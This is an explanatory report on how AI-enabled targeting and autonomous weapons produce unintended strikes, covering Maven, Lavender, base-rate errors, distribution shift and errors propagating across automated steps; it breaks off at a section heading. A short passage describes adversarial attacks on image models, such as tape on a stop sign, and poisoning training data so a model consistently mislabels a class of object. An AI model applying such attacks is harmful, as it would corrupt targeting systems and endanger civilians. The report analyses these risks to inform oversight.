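# Unintended operational consequences of autonomy in AI-enabled warfare: the main failure modes

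## Which military decisions AI now takes or shapes

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search imagery for possible targets, rank them, match weapons to them and, in a smaller number of weapons, attack without further human action. These systems are either decision-support systems, which find, rank or propose targets or actions for a person to approve, or autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them. Both can produce results that no commander wanted, such as a strike on the wrong building or an exchange of fire that nobody ordered. How this happens depends on which decisions the software makes or influences along the sequence of steps that soldiers call the kill chain.

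The main example is the Maven Smart System, the US military's principal targeting software. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 and first used to sort through drone video. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after staff protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. If that number doubles every six months, as Palantir claims, it would be near 80,000 a year later.

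### The kill chain, step by step

The chain runs from finding a target through identifying it, deciding on an attack and striking, to assessing the result.

In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones recorded more video than analysts could search for targets, and some footage went unreviewed. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. Maven takes in drone video, satellite and radar imagery, intercepted signals and documents. At US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, it drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models, which are programs that label objects in pictures, search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target on the user's screen. A person then confirms or rejects the label. At these volumes, analysts cannot also check every image in which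 the models marked nothing, so the models largely determine what analysts look at.

Before an object labelled "truck" becomes a target, someone has to establish who uses the truck, whether it can lawfully be attacked, and whether the information is still true. Intelligence staff do this by comparing sources and consulting "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools. Maven helps by bringing the material together on one map. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff had once spent 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it.

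Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, became part of the system in late 2024, when Palantir began supplying Anthropic's model Claude on classified networks. Analysts can use them to ask questions in ordinary English, and a former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that the models can take in thousands of computer-vision detections and pick out patterns over time. Accounts differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, wrote that commanders can use the combined system to generate target lists and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes the language model as an interface that coordinates Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets. Much of the public detail comes from Palantir's demonstrations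 and documents, which are better evidence of what the software can do than of how staff use it in wartime.

In weapon pairing, a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for a given target, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. A specialist called a weaponeer used to do this work with separate tools. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike, and the commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves it.

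The user can order the strike from the same screen. Most weapons then go where people have sent them, though some steer themselves over the last stretch. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that destroys itself on its target, could keep pursuing a target that an operator had selected even after losing the data link. Only autonomous weapons select their targets after people have launched them.

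After an attack, staff assess the effects through drone and satellite feeds. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A wrong damage report can therefore lead to another attack.

### Targets listed in advance and targets found during operations

Military staffs distinguish deliberate targets, which they study and list before an attack, from targets that appear during operations, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter.

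Deliberate targeting is slow and passes through many offices. In the sequence Defense One takes from Shashank Joshi of *The Economist*, a commander asks for options for a given scenario. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, a weaponeer matches munitions to them, and a lawyer gives advice. A plans directorate turns the database into a war plan, which operations staff use to write air tasking orders for the units. Years may pass between a target's first entry in the database and the strike, and the entry can become dangerously outdated in that time. The primary school in Minab, Iran, that a US missile hit on 28 February 2026 had once been part of a military base.

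Information about a target found during operations is fresh, but a launcher may be gone in ten minutes, so staff must finish the same checks in that time or skip them. Software that shortens each step is most attractive for these targets. It also lets staff revise a long list of planned targets in hours, and the two kinds of work begin to merge when new detections go straight into the lists.

### What the speed figures measure

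During the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets, ten times what CSIS says was possible before the system existed. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in those exercises matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled time-critical targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom.

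Both figures measure output, and neither comes with a count of errors. Many of the first-day targets presumably came from lists that staff had built up well beforehand, so the rate of one strike every 86 seconds is not necessarily the rate at which people made decisions. To illustrate the pressure, if a cell of 20 people, each working twelve hours, had to handle 1,000 targets in a day, each target would get about fourteen minutes of one person's attention. The staff behind the Iran campaign was presumably much larger, with a wider range of duties.

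CSIS holds that the system speeds up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour. Cukor's figures lend this some support. If most of the old effort went into fetching data, a machine can save that time without reducing the analysis, and can even leave more time for it. Defense One, by contrast, sees the Iran campaign as a sign that targeting now runs faster than people can validate the steps between generating a target and selecting it. Commanders decide whether to use the saved hours for checking or for more targets, and the public figures cover only the number of targets.

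### Degrees of autonomy

A system with a human in the loop needs a person's approval for each engagement, while one with a human on the loop proceeds unless the person supervising it steps in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* compares these academic terms with the Pentagon's three related levels. A semi-autonomous weapon, which roughly matches "in the loop", engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon, which roughly matches "on the loop", selects targets itself while someone watches and can stop it. An autonomous weapon needs no further intervention after activation.

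How autonomous a weapon is depends heavily on how an armed force chooses to use it. The American arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, and the drone can fly the whole mission by itself. But the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final decision on each target, which puts the operator in the loop. An armed force could turn the same drone into an autonomous weapon by changing its procedures, without modifying the drone.

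Some weapons can already select and attack targets without a human operator. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them. According to Ukrainian intelligence, Russia's V2U drone, deployed in February 2025, can use AI to select and attack targets after losing all radio contact. A 2021 UN report suggested that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to any operator, but the manufacturer rejects that description.

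The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is also unclear in written policy. The Pentagon gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a group that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones launched at such a formation twenty minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft saw it. When the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, it is doubtful whether a human selected the ones they hit.

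Maven falls outside this scale because it does not fire weapons. A person approves every strike it proposes and is in that sense fully in the loop, but software has chosen much of what that person sees. The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" do not indicate how good the person's grounds for approval are.

### Written rules and trained models

Weapons that can fire automatically are older than modern AI. The Phalanx gun shoots down missiles close to a ship, the Navy's Aegis system directs a fleet's air defence, and the Army's Patriot batteries intercept aircraft and missiles. Under defined conditions, each can select and engage a target without a person firing each shot. These systems follow rules that engineers wrote in advance. For example, a rule might classify an object as hostile if it approaches above a certain speed, is on a course towards the ship, and returns no friendly signal.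 The same input always gives the same output, and after an accident an engineer can trace which rule applied and why.

Engineers build a computer-vision model by feeding thousands of labelled pictures to a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure adjusts the numbers until the network's answers match the labels. Nobody writes a rule for "tank", so the program contains the arithmetic that turns pictures into scores but no statement of what makes a picture score high. Testers have to learn how the model behaves by trying it on examples, and these trials cover only the conditions they thought to include. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) stresses in a 2026 paper that such a model may give confident wrong answers outside the conditions of its training, with no warning to the operator.

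The older weapons do differ from those that use trained models, but they have also caused tragic accidents, as ARI acknowledges, and a rule that engineers can read may still be wrong for the situation. Aegis and Patriot monitor the sky, where there are few objects and most behave in known ways. Trained models have extended automatic recognition to vehicles under cover and to people on the ground, among civilians. Some of the added risk comes from this change in setting and would exist with any software.

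### US policy in 2026

American policy pushes the military to adopt AI quickly and keeps a layer of review for weapons. In January 2026 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, issued an AI strategy in which Secretary Pete Hegseth stressed adoption at "wartime speed". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that on 9 January he also ordered new conditions for companies that supply AI models. The Pentagon then demanded that Anthropic permit "any lawful use" of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which obliges contractors to remove its models from their Pentagon work. Anthropic has challenged the designation in court.

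The Department of Defense's rules for autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which contains no general ban on autonomous weapons. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. US diplomats described this standard in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level varies with the situation. It is weaker than requiring a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the policy did not contain that phrase. Defense One's report that policy still requires people to select every target is best read as a description of how targeting staffs work.

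Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems, such as Phalanx, that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects. The directive also excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". That wording appears to exclude Maven, although Maven is used in far more strikes than any autonomous weapon the United States is known to have.

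In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. It also left commanders accountable for the use of AI at every level. The deadline fell in early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version, and the latest confirmed text dates from January 2023.

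Congress has been working on its own rules. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer the Arms Control Association was unsure whether the Senate's rules would survive.

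The Pentagon has few people to apply such rules. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan were incomplete in April (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Meanwhile, the department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. An internal memo calls for a first operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

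### What counts as an unintended consequence

The directive's stated purpose includes reducing failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". "Unintended operational consequence" is a somewhat wider term. It means a result of using an AI-enabled system in an operation, where the responsible commander neither sought nor knowingly accepted that result, and where it arose from the system, the people who operate it, or the interaction between them. Examples include a wrongful strike, which is an attack on a person or object that the attacker would not have struck had the facts been known, a clash that escalates beyond anyone's orders, and a defensive system that fails to fire.

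Suppose a missile destroys a family's house next to an enemy radar. If the commander knew it was a house and wanted it hit, the harm is deliberate, whatever software was used. If the commander aimed at the radar and judged that the house would probably be destroyed too, the loss is accepted collateral damage, which the law of war allows within limits. If the enemy fired the missile, the loss is enemy action. If the strike went ahead because a model or an old database entry had labelled the house a radar station, the loss is an unintended consequence.

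Two cases are hard to fit under the definition of "unintended". In the first, the enemy puts a decoy transmitter on the roof of a house, and a radar-seeking weapon flies into it. This counts as unintended because the attacker's own weapon did the damage against the attacker's wishes. The Pentagon's original 2012 directive, as excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), similarly lists enemy cyber attack among the causes of failure, alongside human error, coding errors and degraded communications. In the second, harder case, a commander knows that a system mislabels, say, one object in a hundred, and uses it anyway. The commander has accepted an error rate but not the loss of any particular house. Each loss still counts as unintended because of how it came about, but the commander is still to blame for accepting the rate.

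These failures enter the chain at different places, and the following sections cover five types in turn. In recognition errors, software or people mistake one thing for another. In transmission errors, a wrong entry passes from step to step and gains credibility on the way. In approval errors, the person who could have stopped the strike lets it through. In instruction errors, a system carries out an order in a way its author did not mean. In interaction errors, systems that each work as designed produce a bad result together. Late discovery makes all of these worse, because an unnoticed error keeps producing strikes.

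## Recognition errors: taking the wrong thing for a target

Recognition errors, such as taking a bus for a missile launcher or a farm worker for a fighter, come early in the kill chain, and the later steps build on them. How often they happen depends on the quality of the model, how many real targets there are, how far the battlefield differs from the training images, and what the enemy does to mislead the sensors.

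### From a picture to a flag

A detection model receives a picture as a grid of pixel values. It proposes rectangles that may contain an object and calculates a raw score in each rectangle for every label it has learned, such as "tank", "truck" or "car". Many models then use a formula called softmax to turn the raw scores into shares that add up to one. The formula raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Raw scores of 6 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car" therefore give "tank" a share of about 98 per cent.

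The software flags an object by drawing a box around it when this share, the object's score, exceeds a threshold such as 0.5. On video, the model scores each frame separately, so a vehicle half hidden by a tree might score 0.53 in one frame and 0.48 in the next, and its box would flicker. When analysts in Somalia used the first Maven models at the end of 2017, the boxes flickered, the software marked far too much, and the analysts soon stopped using it, as Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026).

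The same method works on records about people, such as where a phone has been and whom its owner calls. The score then measures how closely a person's records resemble those of people analysts have already labelled as militants. Everyone who scores above the threshold goes on a list. A flag becomes a target nomination when an analyst or another program proposes the flagged person for attack.

### Base rates and thresholds

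Suppose a system examines 100,000 objects, of which 1,000 are real targets. (These numbers are invented.) The system finds 90 per cent of the real targets and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It produces 900 correct flags and 990 false ones, so only 48 per cent of its flags are right, even though it classifies almost 99 per cent of all objects correctly.

If the same model is used in a theatre with only 100 real targets among 100,000 objects, it produces 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 8 per cent of its flags are right. The model is no worse than before, but the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines, has fallen from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of real targets the model finds, and f the share of other objects it wrongly flags, the share of flags that are right is bd / (bd + (1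 − b)f).

A stricter threshold lowers both the share of targets found (d) and the share of other objects wrongly flagged (f). Suppose it cuts d to 70 per cent and f to 0.1 per cent.

| Real targets among 100,000 objects | Threshold | Targets found | Targets missed | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Original | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 1,000 | Stricter | 700 | 300 | 99 | 88% |
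| 100 | Original | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |
| 100 | Stricter | 70 | 30 | 100 | 41% |

The stricter setting removes nine in ten mistaken flags, but the model misses three times as many targets. In the theatre with few targets, most flags are still wrong. For nine in ten flags in that theatre to be correct while the model finds 90 per cent of the targets, it could wrongly flag only about one object in 10,000.

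The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A unit that expects a missile attack within minutes has reason to accept many false alarms, provided that someone checks them before anyone fires. The base rate of targets also falls during a campaign, because the first strikes destroy the targets in the open and the enemy hides the rest. The same model at the same threshold will therefore give a growing share of false flags, and a commander who judges it by its early results will trust it too much later.

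American planning for a war over Taiwan relies on a similar calculation. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss why planners would tolerate more error at sea than in a city. Officials told Manson that merchant ships would have had time to leave a declared war zone, so anything still there would be hostile. In effect, the planners assume a very high base rate of hostile ships. If they are right, even a crude model would make few mistakes, but it could not tell enemy ships from fishing boats that stayed or from ships on its own side.

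### Distribution shift

Engineers test a model on a set of pictures, measuring how many targets it finds and how many other objects it wrongly flags. The results hold only for conditions similar to those in the pictures. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used.

Much of Maven's early training footage came from drones over the Middle East. When the US military used the models in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower, Manson told The Wire China. In Ukraine in 2022, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models failed to recognise tanks in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one whose turret had been blown off, which made them useless for damage assessment.

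A change of camera angle can be enough to cause recognition errors. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) describes a 2021 Air Force test in which a target recognition system correctly detected missile threats only 25 per cent of the time when given footage from a different perspective than the one in its training data.

A model can be confident and wrong because softmax always divides 100 per cent among the labels that the model has, whatever the picture shows. A snow-covered tractor is not a tank, a truck or a car, but if those are the only labels, "tank" may get nearly all of the score. Detectors usually have a further label for "background", but they learn it from the same footage, so it may cover sand and scrub but not snowdrifts. A high score means only that the object resembles one label much more than the others, so a model can give a high score to an object unlike anything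 in its training data. A threshold that engineers chose for the desert may therefore let through far more false alarms elsewhere, even though the scores look as high as before.

Retraining helped after the failures in Ukraine. The Maven team collected new satellite images, including pictures of the long column of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv, and its suppliers retrained the models, sometimes overnight, until the scores recovered. By May 2022, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, as many as 267 in one day. But the invasion had begun in February, and an armed force that counts on AI for speed needs it most in the opening days. It must therefore have pictures of the enemy's equipment in the right landscape and season before the war starts. In 2023, the United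 States began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels.

### How accurate Maven's detectors have been

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy of about 80 per cent for people, vehicles and buildings one week into Maven's first combat trials, but Kraus's review of Manson's book reports that more than half of the detections in the same early period were incorrect. These figures may both be true, because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that a model finds or the share of its flags that are right. The model in the worked example finds 90 per cent of the targets, yet most of its flags are false.

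The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Toh and Ayoub, it said Maven correctly identified a tank about 60 per cent of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30 per cent of the time in falling snow, while soldiers did so 84 per cent of the time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 60 and 84 per cent, but for objects in general, and attributes the human figure to analysts who worked with the 18th Airborne Corps. Both accounts rely on Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't provide independent measurements. Neither gives the rate of false flags, and without it nobody can work out how many of Maven's flags were right.

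The comparison also leaves out volume. Maven's developers told Manson that they struggled to test the models because they had no general baseline for human performance. They also argued that the comparison was unfair, since software can search areas that no human team could cover and leave the checking to people. This argument has some merit. During a live raid in Somalia, an algorithm marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed. If a model finds 60 per cent of tanks, an analyst finds 84 per cent, and their misses are unrelated, together they would find about 94 per cent. In practice the combined figure would probably be lower, because snow and camouflage hide tanks from both, and the analyst would also have to sort out the model's false flags.

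These percentages are out of date because engineers have since retrained the models. Later public accounts give impressions but few figures. In 2025 the Maven team showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Dan Caine, a model that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson told The Wire China in 2026 that accuracy was still "not where anyone would want it to be", despite the enormous amount of data collected. On a drone boat with a single camera, one drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. More than 100,000 people now rely on Maven, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

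### The label problem

An observer who gets close enough to a vehicle can check whether it is a tank, but "militant" and "hostile" are conclusions about a person's membership, conduct or intentions, and no sensor records these directly. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, gives the example of a child crouching by a road. The child may be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and the picture may be the same in each case.

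A model trained to recognise hostile people learns from examples whose labels come from analysts' earlier judgements. The model learns to reproduce those judgements, including the mistaken ones. Tests do not expose the problem, because they usually score the model by how often it agrees with the same kind of label. Even for physical objects, good labels have been hard to get. Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who worked inconsistently and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images. The agency that oversees part of the project now has a contract of about $700 million for labelling alone.

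A model also needs examples of what is not a target. In the Gaza war of May 2021, Israel used a system called the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites for attack. A review by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the system had data on targets but lacked data on non-targets, because the army had discarded the intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. Without such data, a model has little from which to learn to tell the two apart. The institute's vice president hoped that the army had since corrected the problem.

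Using a pattern of behaviour in place of a judgement about a person can lead a system to flag the wrong person. SKYNET, an American intelligence programme, used phone locations and other data from Pakistan to identify suspected terrorists. According to Toh and Ayoub, it mistook a journalist for a member of al-Qaeda because he regularly travelled to areas with known terrorist activity to report on them. The phone data may have been correct. A reporter who covers militants and a courier who works for them can leave similar traces, and a better sensor would not tell them apart.

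A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019 may be a similar case. As US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a man named Barakat, told the broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press (Shabibi, 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but people wrongly judged it to be a threat in the middle of a raid, when anything that moved nearby could look hostile.

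Ramos believes that ground combat needs human judgement and that more data and computing power will not change that. His own experience shows how hard that judgement is. In 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were approaching. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. People can at least ask another question or wait when a scene makes no sense, but Ramos saw no contradiction that would have prompted him to do either.

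### Lavender

The most widely discussed attempt to score people is Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Abraham (2024), relying on six Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *'Lavender'* that the army had marked tens of thousands of Gazans as suspects for assassination, with little human oversight. Abraham told Democracy Now! that the list held as many as 37,000 people.

Lavender reportedly gives each person a score for how likely he is to belong to an armed group. Toh and Ayoub point out that the signs such a system may use are weak, such as being in a chat group with a suspect or often changing phone number or address. The war makes these signs weaker. When most of a population has fled its homes, a change of address is very weak evidence that someone belongs to an armed group, and a model trained on data from quieter times will be subject to a severe distribution shift.

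According to the officers, the army approved Lavender for wide use after a check of a sample from the list found it 90 per cent accurate. This figure appears to be the share of flags that were correct, so it already accounts for the base rate. If it held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people listed were wrongly included. If the system scored some two million residents, it would have wrongly flagged fewer than one civilian in 500, which is a small error rate by most standards.

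The 90 per cent figure can apply only to the threshold in force when staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less closely, and more of them will be civilians. In a hypothetical list of 20,000 names that is 90 per cent right, 2,000 people are wrongly listed. If the army lowers the threshold until the list has 37,000 names, and half of the added names are wrong, the number of wrongly listed people rises to 10,500 and only 72 per cent of the list is right. The actual list did change in length, since the reported 37,000 was a peak, but the army has not disclosed what threshold it used or how much of the change came from moving it.

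The accuracy measured in the sample check also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza and had civil servants and police as well as fighters, so a link to the organisation does not prove that someone is a fighter. A checker who accepted any link as confirmation would have overestimated the list's accuracy.

The army denied the central claim in 2024, stating that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. One officer, however, defended the use of Lavender, saying that junior militants did not justify much manpower or time, so the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error. If that is accurate, the army did not intend the individual wrongful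 strikes that resulted, but it knowingly accepted the error rate that led to them.

Only a little more has become public since then. Toh and Ayoub, in 2026, still attribute the scoring to press reports and add that several media investigations found analysts' checks to be uneven. Internal documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026 describe software that the Israeli army used extensively over Gaza to detect and classify targets in drone video. The documents confirm that the army relies heavily on automated recognition, but this technology is different from the scoring of people. The figure for Lavender's error rate still comes from the officers' testimony, and nobody outside the army can calculate how many wrongful strikes the system contributed to.

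### Decoys, jamming and spoofing

An enemy who knows roughly which features raise the software's score for a target can cause recognition errors on purpose. A decoy copies the shape, heat or radio signal of a real target. Jamming drowns out a signal, which leaves the software with less data. Spoofing replaces a true signal with a false one, for example to make a drone's navigation system report the wrong position.

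Decoys increase the number of false flags. If the enemy in the first worked example adds 1,000 decoys that the model flags as often as real targets, there will be 900 more false flags, and the share of flags that are right will drop from 48 to 32 per cent. Many of the resulting strikes would only waste ammunition, but a strike on a decoy next to a house endangers the people inside. Disguising military targets as civilian objects can be worse for civilians. If fighters travel in ordinary vans and engineers respond by training the model to flag vans, it will flag civilians' vans too.

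Trained models can also make mistakes that a person looking at the same object would not. ARI cites experiments in which a few pieces of tape on a stop sign led an image-recognition system to classify it as a speed limit sign. An opponent may also tamper with the training data (data poisoning) so that the model consistently mistakes one class of object for another. Tests on similarly corrupted data would not reveal this, because the model is doing what it learned to do. ARI's examples come from research, not combat, and an enemy would need to know a lot about a military model to copy them.

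ARI concludes that people must stay involved because they can recognise attacks that algorithms cannot. For example, no driver would mistake the taped stop sign for a speed limit sign. But a good decoy can fool people too, and armies were building dummy tanks to deceive human observers long before computer vision existed.

### Drones that finish the attack alone

Jamming is also one of the main reasons for putting recognition software on the weapon itself. In Ukraine, an operator who steers a drone by radio may lose the link shortly before impact. Some drones therefore trail a fibre-optic cable, and others have terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of the flight.

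The errors that terminal guidance can produce depend on what the software has to recognise. In 2024 an unnamed source told CNN, as Kyiv Independent reported, that some Ukrainian long-range drones carried a computer with satellite and terrain data and could strike within metres of the planned point despite jamming. Such a drone recognises a place and will hit it even if the soldiers have left and someone else has moved in. Other drones follow an object that the operator has selected on the video, but smoke or a passing car can cause the software to follow the wrong object after the link is lost. A drone that has to find its own target, as Russia's V2U reportedly can, is subject to all the problems of thresholds and unfamiliar conditions described above, and no one can call it back.

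Evidence from 2026 suggests that American developers have found this last task very difficult. In her conversation with Bateman, Manson said that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the US drones she had investigated. The algorithms arrived late and were hard to fit to many different types of drone. The CIA took early versions of two American autonomous systems, an aerial drone and an armed jet ski, to the region to test them. Toh and Ayoub report that AI-enabled drones from US start-ups fell short of their advertised range in Ukraine and were vulnerable to fairly basic jamming. These are mostly failures to work at all, rather than attacks on the wrong thing.

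There is little public evidence on how often terminal guidance picks the wrong object, but even a low error rate matters in a war of this scale. Manson expects Ukraine and Russia to build about four million drones each in 2026. If one in a hundred of one side's drones selected its own target, and one in a hundred of those selected wrongly, that would be 400 attacks on the wrong target. The hit rates that manufacturers advertise would not reveal these errors, because a drone that destroys the wrong vehicle still counts as a hit.

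## How one error travels through a chain of automated steps

If a program wrongly flags a building as a barracks, the error does no harm until a later step treats it as fact, such as when one program adds the building to a target list and another assigns a weapon to it. This is error propagation, and it can happen even if every later step works perfectly. For example, a weapon-pairing program can correctly choose the best bomb for a building that is not a barracks.

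In *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, a study of self-driving cars, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call an error primary if a step makes it by itself and propagated if bad input triggers it. Bad input makes a later error more likely but not certain. The wrong output also doesn't show where the problem began. After a strike on the wrong building, investigators can't tell from the crater alone whether the error came from the weapon's guidance, an analyst or a ten-year-old database entry.

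Most measurements of how errors spread come from groups of AI agents. Each agent is a program built around a language model that does one part of a task and passes the result on. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, disabled one agent in such a group and then tried to find it. Picking the agent whose output had changed most identified the disabled agent 43 per cent of the time. A method that first subtracted the changes passed on from earlier agents identified it 77 per cent of the time.

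### Records that were once true

A stale record is one that was correct when written but is now wrong. Suppose a militia rents a building as an office and an analyst enters it in a database. Two years later the militia moves out and a clinic moves in, but nobody updates the entry. Its coordinates are still exact and its format is still valid, so it will pass every automatic check that uses only the entry itself.

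As an invented example, suppose a database lists 5,000 buildings and 2 per cent of them change use each year. If nobody rechecks the entries, about 480 are wrong after five years and about 915 after ten. Adding new, correct entries can hide these errors by keeping the average accuracy high.

In the kill chain, outdated entries cause errors when staff identify a target. They also affect no-strike lists. If a school opened after the last update, the software finds no match for its coordinates and reports no obstacle. Copies make the problem worse, because a planning cell that exported a list in March will still have the old entry after another office corrects the original in April. Unconnected databases, which appear to have played a part at Minab, can hold conflicting versions for years.

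According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon acknowledged in 2018 that it had "multiple disjointed and stovepiped information systems". Maven is partly a response to this problem. Joining the databases helps corrections reach everyone, but it also helps mistakes spread. Old information can also enter the recognition software through its training data. *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021), a student report from the US Naval Postgraduate School, lists outdated or faulty training data among the hazards of using AI in air defence.

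### What a handover leaves out

When one program passes a result to another, it usually sends only what the next program needs. A weapon-pairing program needs a location and a type of target. It can run without the detection score, the date of the image or the name of the source, so the earlier program may leave these out. The date and source are part of the result's provenance, the record of where information came from, when, and how it was changed.

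Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe how information about uncertainty is lost when one agent hands a result to another. The first agent may have weighed several options, but it has to pass on one, and the next agent receives the same message whether the choice was a near-tie or an easy one. Shi and colleagues call this confidence laundering, because an uncertain guess is passed on as if it were a finished result. Similarly, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 draws the same box around a vehicle that scored 0.53 and one that scored 0.98.

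The chance that the chain contains an error grows with each step. Suppose one step is 90 per cent sure that a phone belongs to a militant, the next is 90 per cent sure that the phone is in a certain house, and a third is 90 per cent sure that the owner is carrying it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps were right, the chance that all three are right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, but a screen that shows only the latest figure will still display 90 per cent.

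Passing the score to the next step would help. In tests by Shi and colleagues, several language models became less overconfident when they received a signal of the earlier agent's uncertainty. But a single number does not show why a result is doubtful, and the remedy depends on the reason. A blurred image can be replaced with another, but if two reports conflict, someone has to find out which is right.

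An agent's confidence is a poor substitute for the missing information. In *Lost in Communication*, Emde, Goel and colleagues (2026) had one agent answer a question and a second relay the answer, and measured the uncertainty of both. The two measurements were only weakly related, even when the relayed content was fixed. The second agent can be sure that it has repeated the answer correctly even when the answer is wrong.

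Repeated summaries also lose expressions of doubt. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models repeatedly passed a text along. About two-thirds of the tracked details disappeared within the first 20 rounds. Places, organisations and key figures tended to survive, while hedges, quotations and qualifiers vanished quickly. A targeting chain is unlikely to relay a report 20 times, so the overall loss would be smaller. The order of the losses is more worrying, because a note that reads "probably a command post until June, according to one source" could soon become "command post" and still include the address.

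### One source counted as two

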